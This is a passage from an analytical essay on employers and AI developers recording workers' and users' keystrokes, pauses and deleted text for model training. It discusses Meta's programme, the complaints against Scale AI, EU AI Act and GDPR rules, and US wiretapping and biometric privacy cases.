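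Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, says in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) that people should expect some monitoring on a work-issued machine. She says this with regret, and employees who expect monitoring have not necessarily consented to it. They may also accept monitoring that protects the company from hackers without accepting the use of the same records to train a model.

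Owning equipment also does not by itself give a company the right to everything the equipment records. A company may not film people in its changing rooms, even though it owns them. Meta's argument is therefore strongest for the menus of its own internal software and weakest for Gmail, where an employee's messages may concern her doctor or her landlord. A keystroke log can also contain text she deleted before sending, such as an angry reply to a manager.

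### Whether hesitations and slips are part of the job

Most office contracts are closer to paying for time and effort than for results. Under such a contract, the three seconds an employee spends looking at the wrong menu while rescheduling a meeting are part of what Meta pays for. If her salary paid only for results, Meta would be entitled to the rescheduled meeting, but the wrong menu would be her own business. Some hesitation is also part of the job. An engineer who stops to think before deleting a database is exercising judgement, and an AI agent that learned to stop at the same point would be a better agent.

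But paying for an hour of someone's work does not entitle an employer to every fact the hour reveals about her. The engineer owes her employer her judgement about the database, but not the information that her typing slows down after a bad night or has become less steady since she changed medication. A detailed recording can contain all of this, and no filter could cleanly separate pauses caused by the task from those with personal causes.

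The employer's purpose matters more here than the origin of the pause. Mouse paths from thousands of people, without names or dates, mostly show how to operate menus, but a year of paths stored under one employee's name shows how she is changing. The first use is plausibly part of the job. The second needs a separate justification, and European Union law largely forbids it at work when it amounts to inferring her emotions. Meta's promise about performance reviews set the limit in roughly the right place. However, Meta kept data sensitive enough to cause alarm when the whole company could read it, so employees had to trust the company's security as well as its intentions.

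### Authorisation by the workforce as a whole

Employees who cannot safely refuse the recording on their own may be able to do so as a group. Their representatives can bargain over what the software records, hire an expert to examine it, and reopen the agreement if the company breaks it. An employer also finds it harder to punish a whole workforce than one engineer.

German law gives this force by requiring employers to get the agreement of the works council, where employees have elected one, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. As with a review board in medical research, the party that benefits does not set the terms alone. A union can obtain similar terms by bargaining. *Another Path for AI Regulation* (Le Bonniec, 2024) also considers how unions could use data-protection rights collectively.

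Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a group that helps workers organise, told ABC News that many employers who openly use surveillance tools involve employee boards in reviewing them. If a board can only comment, it gives the company useful advice, but the company still authorises its own surveillance.

The petition at Meta had no formal power either. It probably led to the 30-minute pause, but the recording continued until the data exposure. It is also poor evidence of what most employees wanted. If 8,000 people were a tenth of the workforce, the 1,800 who signed were a little over 2 per cent of it, though a larger share of the Americans whom the programme covered. The rest may have been content, indifferent or afraid to sign while Meta was choosing whom to lay off. A secret ballot could have distinguished these groups.

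If 60 per cent of employees voted for the recording in a fair ballot and their works council agreed to it, the other 40 per cent would still not have consented, and the majority cannot waive the minority's claims. Collective agreements routinely bind minorities on matters such as shift patterns, which workplaces could hardly function without sharing. Recording is different because software can record at one desk and not at the next. The workforce can therefore negotiate the limits of a programme and still leave each person free to stay out of it.

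An employee who opts out is still partly exposed if her colleagues take part, because her messages appear on their screens. That calls for a collective rule, such as excluding chat and email for everyone. A majority might also accept recording in return for higher pay, even if this harmed a few people whose disabilities make their typing easy to recognise. The law can limit such bargains. In *K GmbH* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that workplace agreements about employees' data must comply with the general rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and that courts can review whether they do.

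### The accusation against Scale AI

Freelancers have less access to any of this because works councils mainly represent employees. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Scale AI, a company in which Meta owns 49 per cent. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports that more than 900,000 freelancers on Scale's platform Outlier write prompts and rank answers to train AI systems for Meta, OpenAI, Google and others. The freelancers are paid to give explicit feedback, and noyb alleges that Scale illegally tracks them while they work.

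Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Noyb also alleges that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Nothing reported so far shows that Scale trained models on these records, which it could also use to check on the workers.

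Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). No regulator has established any wrongdoing.

Scale defends itself by appealing to consent, which Meta did not seek when it launched its programme. By Nozick's test, Scale's terms could look like an offer, since Scale owes a freelancer no work and she does not lose a job by refusing. But if she already pays her rent with money from Outlier, she would lose that income by refusing, much as an employee would. Her consent also means less if she cannot find out what she agreed to, and EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) lists unanswered requests for data among the allegations.

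Nine hundred thousand freelancers who mostly never meet would find it hard to elect anyone to bargain for them. An organisation such as noyb can partly make up for this by taking their complaints to regulators. The freelancers did not elect noyb, but this matters less than it would for a works council, because noyb is asking regulators to enforce rights the freelancers already have, not agreeing to anything on their behalf.

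## European Union law on inferences, emotion recognition and AI training

Noyb wants regulators to enforce the rights that Scale's freelancers have under the GDPR, which covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a narrower ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

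### One angry message, read in two ways

The ban applies only when a system infers emotions from biometric data, meaning personal data that technical processing extracts from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, these include a person's face, voice, eye movements and way of typing. The content of written text is not biometric data, so software may infer anger from what an employee writes but not from how she types.

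Suppose an insurance clerk asks her company's AI assistant for a table, and it gets the table wrong three times. She types "This is useless", deletes it, waits, and then sends "Fine. I'll do it by hand." One program labels her angry based on the message she sent. Another gives her the same label based only on the long pause and the fast, uneven typing after it. The AI Act allows her employer to use the first program but not the second.

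This distinction roughly matches what the clerk meant to reveal. She chose her words, but few people control their typing rhythm. However, the ban does not stop software from inferring anger from the sentence she deleted, because that is text too. It also would not cover Claude Code's list of swear words, even when people use the program at work. It does cover software that infers an employee's anger from a raised voice, even if he raised it on purpose to show his anger.

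Lawmakers had other reasons for the ban. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the science of reading emotions, because people express them differently across cultures and situations, and the European Commission adds that workers and students are in a weak position. Both points give little reason to treat rhythm differently from words, because software also misreads words, as with sarcasm, and an employer has the same power over the clerk whichever signal it uses.

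A better argument for distinguishing text from typing rhythm is that people can guard their words more easily. An employee who knows that software reads her messages can write carefully, but she can't do much about her typing rhythm. A ban on inferring emotions from text might also cover any workplace assistant that detects a complaint and apologises.

### Systems that never name an emotion

The European Commission considers it emotion recognition when software concludes that a newsreader is happy, but not when it only counts how often she smiles. The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction, so the ban would probably cover a system that labelled employees "dissatisfied" based on where they looked. It is less clear whether the ban would cover software that, like Chang and colleagues', only predicted which of two answers a worker preferred.

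Reward models are harder to classify. The network in EMPATHIC predicted rewards from facial movements without labeling anyone happy or angry. A developer who trained a workplace assistant this way could argue that the system inferred rewards, not emotions. A regulator might reject this, since the Commission warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is unsettled whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function.

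The Future of Privacy Forum also questions the Commission's definition of biometric data. Under the GDPR, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The Commission does not apply that condition to the AI Act, although the Act's preamble ties its definition to the GDPR's. If the Court of Justice applied the GDPR's condition to the Act, many systems that infer emotions from typing could fall outside the ban, because they don't need to identify anyone.

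It is also unclear how far the word "workplace" extends. The Commission interprets it broadly, to include virtual spaces, contractors and job applicants. In its examples, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. A programmer who uses a coding assistant at work is both an employee of her company and a customer of the assistant's provider. If the assistant inferred frustration from her typing and her employer never found out, the concern about unequal power at work would be weaker. But the ban has no exception for outside companies, so a cautious developer would assume that it applies.

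### Exceptions and the duty to inform

The European Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly. An employer may not monitor staff for burnout, but it may detect stress in someone who works with dangerous chemicals, as long as it does not use the data to judge that person's performance. Systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers do not need the exception, because the Act does not treat tiredness as an emotion.

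Companies may generally use emotion recognition outside work and education, but the AI Act classes it as high-risk. This classification imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight, which lawmakers have postponed until 2 December 2027 (Barczentewicz, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*).

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, with an exception for law enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* says the duty also covers systems that analyse recordings afterwards. A company that turned on Google's Affective Dialog for its support line would therefore probably have to tell its callers.

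This is weaker than a requirement for consent, since a caller who dislikes the notice can only hang up. It also leaves a gap at home, because the Act does not treat someone who uses a system privately as its "deployer", the party that has to inform people. If an assistant detected emotions, the man who sighed at his smart speaker would not have to warn his sister, and neither would anyone else unless the company behind the speaker counted as a deployer.

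### Inferences as personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate, because opinions and assessments can relate to a person just as facts can. A stored label such as "frustrated at 14:05" is therefore personal data if a company can link it to a user. The user can ask to see it, even if the company's privacy notice never mentions such labels.

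An inferred label such as "annoyed" is harder to correct than a factual error. If a company has a person's date of birth wrong, she can show it her passport, but she has no document to prove that she wasn't annoyed. She also cannot take the label to a competitor, because European regulators interpret the right to data portability as covering what a person typed and how software observed her behave, but not what a company concluded from it.

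Her rights weaken again after training. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board held that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it. One sigh that slightly changed millions of weights would probably be that hard to extract, but a memorised sentence might not be. Even if the finished model is anonymous, the developer needed a legal basis for using personal data to train it.

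### Sensitive facts that data reveals indirectly

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals certain facts, including a person's health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use this data.

In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice decided that the protection of sensitive data extends to facts people can deduce from other data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published these declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The declarations did not state anyone's sexual orientation, but readers could often work it out from the partner's name. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data.

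Later judgments went further. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the protection applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer may have bought them for someone else. The Court is closer here to Rumbold and Wilson than to Mainz, who thought people may infer anything from information they obtained legitimately.

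If the clerk's employer used her typing to infer that she had a tremor, the inference would clearly be health data. But a neurologist might be able to detect a tremor in any long record of typing. If that possibility were enough to make a record sensitive, companies would need explicit consent to keep any such record, even for security. Nobody has settled where the limit lies. A sensible test would be what the data could realistically reveal to the company that holds it. That test would treat a year of keystrokes under one name more strictly than an afternoon's.

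### Changing the purpose of a recording

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must specify why it is collecting data and may not use the data for an incompatible purpose. To judge compatibility, it must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for people, and any safeguards.

Suppose a writing assistant saves unfinished messages so that users can recover them after a crash. The developer could probably also use them to fix a fault in the saving feature. Training a model on them has little to do with recovering lost work, and most users would be surprised to learn of it. The developer would have a better case for training if it had announced both recovery and training as purposes from the start, but it would still need a legal basis for each.

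### Consent and legitimate interest

The GDPR provides six legal bases for using personal data, and AI developers rely mainly on consent and "legitimate interest". Consent requires a clear affirmative act, so silence does not count. Regulators also doubt that employees can usually give consent freely. GitHub could not treat European users who ignored its notice as having consented to training, which helps to explain why it relies on legitimate interest in Europe.

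To rely on legitimate interest, a company must pass a three-part test. It must have a legitimate interest, its use of the data must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The company applies the test first, but regulators can check the result. Newman (2026), in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*, reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies, can review whether AI developers apply the test correctly.

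In Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator requested, the Board explains how the test applies to AI models. It gives particular weight to what people could reasonably expect, which depends on their relationship with the company, the context in which it collected the data, and how it might use the model. A company can meet its duty to inform people and still do something they would not reasonably expect, so informing them is not enough by itself.

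### The test applied to abandoned edits

Suppose a developer wants to train its writing assistant on edits that European users abandon. These include assistant suggestions that users discard and sentences they type but delete before sending.

| Part of the test | The assistant's suggestion | The user's own sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the interest legitimate? | Yes, the developer wants to improve its assistant | Yes, for the same reason |
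| Is the data necessary? | Plausibly, because few users give ratings | Doubtful, because the developer can learn from what users send |
| Would she expect this use? | Perhaps, if the developer explains it clearly | Probably not |
| Do her interests outweigh the developer's? | Probably not, with good safeguards | Probably |

The Board accepts that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, so the remaining questions are whether the processing is necessary and whether the user's interests outweigh the developer's. For discarded suggestions, the developer could reduce the intrusion by keeping only the suggestion, a little of the text around it, and the fact that the user rejected it. The developer does not need her name or a history of everything she has rejected.

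The developer would probably struggle to justify training on the deleted sentences. The user may have deleted one because it contained a secret or an insult, and the developer can't find out which without reading it. Recording only that she deleted something, as Facebook did, would be less intrusive but much less informative.

In *Meta Platforms*, the Court of Justice doubted that a wish to improve a product could outweigh users' rights, so a critic could object that even learning from rejected suggestions fails the test. But the company in that case combined data from much of people's lives online, and a writing assistant that learns from its own rejected suggestions intrudes far less.

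The Board also describes safeguards that could change the outcome of the balancing test, such as waiting between collecting the data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the beginning. Both would help here, because a user could refuse before her reactions had affected the model. The GDPR's ordinary right to object is weaker, since she has to give reasons relating to her own situation and the company can sometimes override them.

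Processing that passes this test may still need consent under a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive. The Directive requires consent for storing information on a person's device or reading it from there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. This exception probably covers sending an unfinished sentence to a server so that the assistant can complete it, but it does not cover sending the sentence only to train a model. The Board interprets "reading" from a device very broadly. Barczentewicz thinks it goes too far, but even under a narrower interpretation, the rule might well apply to a script that collects text nobody has submitted.

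### A right to reasonable inferences

These rules mostly concern how a company gets data and what it uses the data for. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law does too little to address whether the company's conclusions are justified. They cite *YS* (2014), in which the Court of Justice held that applicants for residence permits had a right to see the personal data in their files but not the legal analysis based on it. In their reading, the Court does not regard data protection law as a way to make decisions accurate.

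Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and inform important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences about them that they considered unreasonable.

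Suppose an insurer infers from a customer's slowing keystrokes that she may have Parkinson's disease, and raises her premium. The insurer might be able to show that its method is reliable, but it would struggle to explain why typing in a chat window is an acceptable basis for setting premiums. An assistant's guess that a user disliked a paragraph would not need to be justified, because nothing important depends on it. The proposal would therefore restrict some of the worst uses of unintended signals and leave most training unrestricted.

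Companies may object that they would have to reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice partly addressed this objection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring. It held that a company must explain to a person how it used her data to reach an automated decision. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. The judgment also weakens Wachter and Mittelstadt's complaint that the law neglects decisions, though it gives people a right to an explanation, not to a reasonable conclusion.

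Reliability is a bigger problem for unintended signals than for deliberate ones. To show that its software recognises frustration, a company has to know when people are frustrated, so it may have to ask them or collect more data about them. It would also have to prove reliability separately for each use, since a method like Chang and colleagues' can be good enough for estimating an average but not for making a decision about one person.

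Another objection is that "acceptable" is too vague for a legal test, and companies, regulators and courts could disagree about it for years. Legislators can settle some cases in advance, as they did when they banned emotion recognition at work. Such bans are more predictable, but they cover only the inferences that legislators have thought of.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the AI Act, including the delay to the high-risk duties, has been in force since July 2026. EU institutions are still negotiating the part that would amend the GDPR.

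The Commission wanted to add an Article 88c confirming legitimate interest as a legal basis for developing and operating AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that governments had rejected the idea in the Council, where they negotiate EU laws. According to Barczentewicz, the May compromise then moved much of the clause into the preamble, which can guide interpretation but is not binding in the same way. The compromise also removed an unconditional right to object that the Commission had offered in return.

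Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July, and by September a leaked draft had brought the clause back as Article 88bis. Teachers' unions protested in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), but on 21 October the member states adopted a negotiating position that included the clause, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. This version would let developers rely on legitimate interest both to train AI and to operate it, so the clause would also matter for systems that adapt during a session.

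noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including old data about people who never used the company's products. According to KIberblick, however, companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because the clause refers to the GDPR's existing legal basis and that basis includes the balancing test. KIberblick's reading fits the clause better, but noyb's worry is reasonable. A regulator may find it harder to rule against a company once the law names AI training as something a legitimate interest can support.

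The Council restored the legal basis but apparently not the unconditional right to object. By both accounts, the clause refers to the GDPR's ordinary right, which people already have. Developers would therefore get most of what the Commission had offered them, without the unconditional right that users were supposed to get in exchange. Losing that right is serious for unintended signals, because someone who doesn't want an assistant to learn from her pauses may have no better reason than that she never meant to send them.

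The Council also wants a narrow exception for sensitive data that ends up in training data by accident. Companies would have to delete the data when they found it or, if deletion was not feasible, keep it out of the model's answers. According to Barczentewicz, the May version excluded data from users' prompts, so developers could not have used the exception for what people tell an assistant about their health.

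Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. This is not good evidence that they opposed the AI clause, since Germany's main complaint was about protecting trade secrets. The clause also has critics among compliance professionals. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports a small survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64 per cent of whom opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The survey covered only one industry in one country.

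None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. In October, Stroebele Romero wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

Even the Council's version would leave the ePrivacy Directive's consent rule in place. It would add exceptions, including one for measuring a service's audience with anonymous, aggregated data that the company uses only for that purpose. So a developer that wanted to collect deleted sentences from people's browsers to train a model would probably still need their consent.

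## United States law on interception, inferences and neural data

Congress has never passed a general privacy law like the GDPR, so an American whose deleted sentence ends up in training data would have to rely on narrower statutes, most of them written with other problems in mind. Lawyers most often use California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, a wiretapping law. It requires the consent of everyone in a conversation, whereas federal law usually requires only one person's, and it lets people sue for $5,000 per violation.

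### The tape recorder and the friend on the line

Section 631 of the California Act penalises anyone who reads a message, or tries to learn its contents, "while the same is in transit" without the consent of all parties. Courts do not apply this rule to the parties themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* summarises two old telephone cases that show where this exception ends.

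In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and played the tape to someone else. The court held that he had not eavesdropped, because people always know that the other person on the line is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had a friend listen on an extension while she spoke to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that the friend had eavesdropped. The husband had accepted the risk that his former wife would repeat what he said, but he had a right to control who heard it firsthand.

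The rule seems to protect people's knowledge of their audience more than their secrets, since the tape in *Rogers* could have spread the conversation much further than the friend in *Ribas* could. Marmor similarly holds that privacy protects people's control over how they present themselves. Under this rule, an AI developer whose own assistant talks to a user looks like a party to the conversation, while a company that supplies an assistant to someone else's website may be an eavesdropper.

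### Javier v. Assurance IQ

In January 2019 Florentino Javier filled in an online form that included questions about his health to get a life insurance quote from Assurance IQ. Software from another company, ActiveProspect, recorded his keystrokes and clicks from the moment he arrived and kept the recording on ActiveProspect's servers. He accepted a privacy policy only at the end, by clicking the "View My Quote" button.

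A district judge dismissed the case because Javier had accepted the policy. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Florentino Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2022). As DLA Piper (2022) explains, the court concluded that consent under section 631 has to come before the recording. A company that records first and asks later would fail this test, however clearly it asks.

The case then went to another judge, Charles Breyer, who had to decide whether ActiveProspect was more like the tape recorder or the friend. Some judges had treated such vendors as an extension of the website unless they used the data for their own benefit. Breyer rejected this "extension test" for two reasons. Section 631 has a separate clause about using intercepted information, which would be redundant if reading a message were illegal only when the reader also used it. The court in *Ribas* also had not considered what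 the friend meant to do with what she heard.

Breyer instead considered whether the vendor could use the recording for its own purposes, which a tape recorder cannot do. Javier had alleged that ActiveProspect could do so, but not that it had, and Breyer found this sufficient.

Javier still lost, because the Act gives people one year to sue and he had waited about fifteen months. He said he had not known about ActiveProspect, but Breyer found that the privacy policy had given him enough warning to investigate. The policy therefore started the one-year period even if Javier never read it, although it had come too late to count as consent. The final dismissal came in June 2023, according to Privacy World's *The Close of the Javier Saga* (2023).

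### Training by companies that handle other companies' calls

The capability test matters more when a vendor sells AI, because recordings of customers are valuable training data. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to Verizon and other companies sued over Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which can talk to a caller itself or transcribe the call and suggest replies to a human agent. In June 2024 a judge dismissed the complaint, treating Google as an extension of Verizon (Inside Class Actions, *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls*, 2024).

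The callers amended their complaint, and in February 2025 the court let it proceed under the capability test. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), the judge relied on Google's terms, which allow it to use call data for its own purposes if the business client gives permission. The client here is Verizon, so the permission would come from Verizon and not from the caller. Google said it does not train on the data without that permission, but Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that this did not help its defense.

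The case is still at an early stage. In September 2026, Google was trying to have a third amended complaint dismissed (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case*, 2026), and the court does not seem to have ruled yet.

Otter.ai's assistant joins video meetings, records them and writes transcripts. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs suing Otter allege that it trains its models on the recordings, not just that it could, and that it makes voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings. Otter's privacy policy leaves it to the customer to get consent from everyone else in the meeting.

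Otter argued that it acts only for the meeting's host. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping claims go ahead because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter used conversations to develop its own machine-learning models (Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026)). That allegation would probably satisfy either test. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so neither Google nor Otter has lost on the merits.

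The capability test suits unintended signals quite well because callers cannot see what a vendor trains on. If they had to allege actual training, they would need facts that only the vendor has. The objection is that almost any company that stores recordings could use them, so the test may cover vendors that never do. A vendor might fall outside the test by giving up all rights to the data in its contracts or, more convincingly, by deleting recordings as soon as the call ends, either of which would benefit the caller.

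Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, describe two cases about mood-detecting software that had different outcomes. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a California federal court applied the capability test and let a claim proceed against a vendor accused of secretly analysing calls, including callers' sentiment. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, an Illinois federal court dismissed a claim about similar software at dental clinics. The plaintiff had sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and the court found that transcription and AI analysis were part of the service the provider sold.

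That reasoning covers analysis that helps the clinic answer the call. It would be harder to apply to training a general model, and the court distinguished cases in which companies used intercepted messages for advertising.

### Popa v. Microsoft and the missing injury

Ashley Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law after Microsoft Clarity, a session replay tool, recorded her mouse movements and clicks on a pet shop's website. Her case did not reach the question of AI training. Jazlan and colleagues later found Clarity on three chatbots' pages.

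To sue in a federal court, a person needs "standing", which requires a concrete injury. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a breach of a privacy statute is not enough by itself. The plaintiff must have suffered a harm similar to one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as a highly offensive intrusion. Popa had revealed her taste in pet supplies and the name of her street. The court compared Microsoft's Clarity software to a shop assistant who watches customers to see which aisles are popular.

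This is close to the argument that Goffman's hostess needed no permission to watch her guest eat. But Popa could have seen a shop assistant, and the assistant would not have recorded her visit on another company's computers. MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms* reports that her lawyers argued people have long had a right to act "away from prying eyes", whether or not the matter is sensitive, but the court stood by its decision.

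*Popa* has made other cases harder for plaintiffs. In July 2026 a California judge relied on it to refuse to let website visitors sue as a class, because each visitor would need to show her own injury (Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026)). The same month, another judge dismissed a suit over Gemini features in Gmail and Chat because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged an injury, though they could amend it, according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026).

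*The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that *Popa* could destroy the capability test, because the mere ability to misuse data injures nobody. The Otter ruling suggests a narrower effect. Lee accepted that recording and keeping people's private conversations without consent could be an injury, regardless of what Otter did with them afterwards. The Ninth Circuit also left room for claims about tracking that collects sensitive medical or financial information, so someone whose questions about a pregnancy test reached Clarity would have a much better case than Popa. California courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, so some plaintiffs who fail in federal court can try there.

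### Whether a pause has contents

In her complaint, Popa said she had "communicated" with the website by moving her mouse over products. She had to use that word because wiretapping laws protect communications, though most people don't mean to communicate anything when they move a mouse.

In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that the "contents" of a communication under the federal Wiretap Act are the message a person intended to convey, not information about the message's characteristics generated during the communication. Courts generally interpret section 631 similarly. This interpretation excludes most unintended signals, probably including a caller's hesitation before speaking. Wiretapping law is therefore weakest for the signals people had the least chance to control.

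California also restricts devices that record information such as phone numbers and routing data but not the contents of communications. Lawyers had used these "pen register" rules to sue over website tracking. In 2026 the state passed SB 690, which leaves enforcement of these rules against businesses' websites and apps to the Attorney General and applies to some pending suits. The first version would also have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from the wiretapping rules. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) called this "too blunt" because it could protect real invasions of privacy. As signed, the law does not affect private suits under section 631, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

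The words "in transit" limit those suits further. In *Torres v. Prudential* (2025), a judge ruled for the defendants because the vendor accessed the communications only after they were no longer in transit (Mayer Brown (2025)). Training usually happens days or months after a message arrives, so a vendor that stored messages unread and trained on them later could argue that it never read anything in transit. If courts agreed, these suits would not cover training, the use that many of the plaintiffs care about most.

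### Seeing what a company has concluded

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask larger businesses for the personal information they have collected about them. In an opinion published in March 2022, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded that this includes inferences a business drew itself, such as "likely voter", even if it drew them from public records. His opinion does not bind courts, though they usually give such opinions weight.

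Bonta set two conditions: the business must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information the Act lists, and used it to create a profile of the consumer. In his example, a business that works out a customer's full postcode just to deliver a parcel has not profiled her. He also said that a business may keep its algorithm as a trade secret, but must disclose the inference unless it can show that an exception applies.

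Under this reading, a developer whose assistant stored "easily frustrated" under a user's name would have to disclose it. The parcel example suggests that the developer would not have to disclose an inference of frustration that the assistant used only to shorten its next answer and did not keep. It is less clear how the reading applies to a reward signal. If a developer turns a user's sigh into −0.6 and attaches the number to the paragraph she was reading, the number describes the paragraph more than it describes her. If the developer also removes her name, she probably could not request it.

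The right of access lets a user discover inferences she didn't know about, and since 2023 she has also been able to ask for corrections. Her right to deletion was narrower, because it covered only information that a business had collected *from* her. SB 923, another 2026 law, extends it to information collected *about* her. Bonta had read "collected about" to include inferences that a business generates itself, so the new wording probably lets people have inferences deleted too. California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass.

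None of this changes a model that has already learned from the label. Under AB 1008, a 2024 amendment, personal information can exist inside AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". That might help someone whose phone number a chatbot can recite, but it would do little for someone whose sigh helped to train the chatbot. Regulators can sometimes have a model deleted. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models it had built with users' photos, though Amazon did not have to delete models in the Alexa case. But regulators use such orders to punish unlawful conduct, and a user cannot obtain one by requesting access to her data.

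Employees in California have the same rights of access as consumers. SB 947, signed in 2026, also bars employers from relying on automated systems to infer protected characteristics. The EU's workplace ban targets emotion inference, but SB 947 does not, so a California employer would have more trouble justifying software that infers a disability from someone's typing than software that infers annoyance.

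### Faces, voices and nerves

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Before a company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of someone's retina, iris, hand or face geometry, it must explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless. The Illinois Supreme Court decided in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

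The list does not include gaze or typing rhythm, and a voice recording is not automatically a voiceprint. The claim against Otter is relatively strong here because the plaintiffs say Otter uses voiceprints to recognise people, and Lee allowed that claim to proceed (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026).

Software like EMPATHIC's, which measures facial movements to predict a reward, is a more difficult case. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that data from a face falls outside the Illinois Act if it cannot identify anyone. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not apply because its software measures expressions without being able to identify the person. That may be true, but the person probably cares more about the company reading her mood than recognising her face.

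Colorado and California have each added neural data to their general privacy laws. Both define it as information generated by measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system. Their laws offer different protection:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
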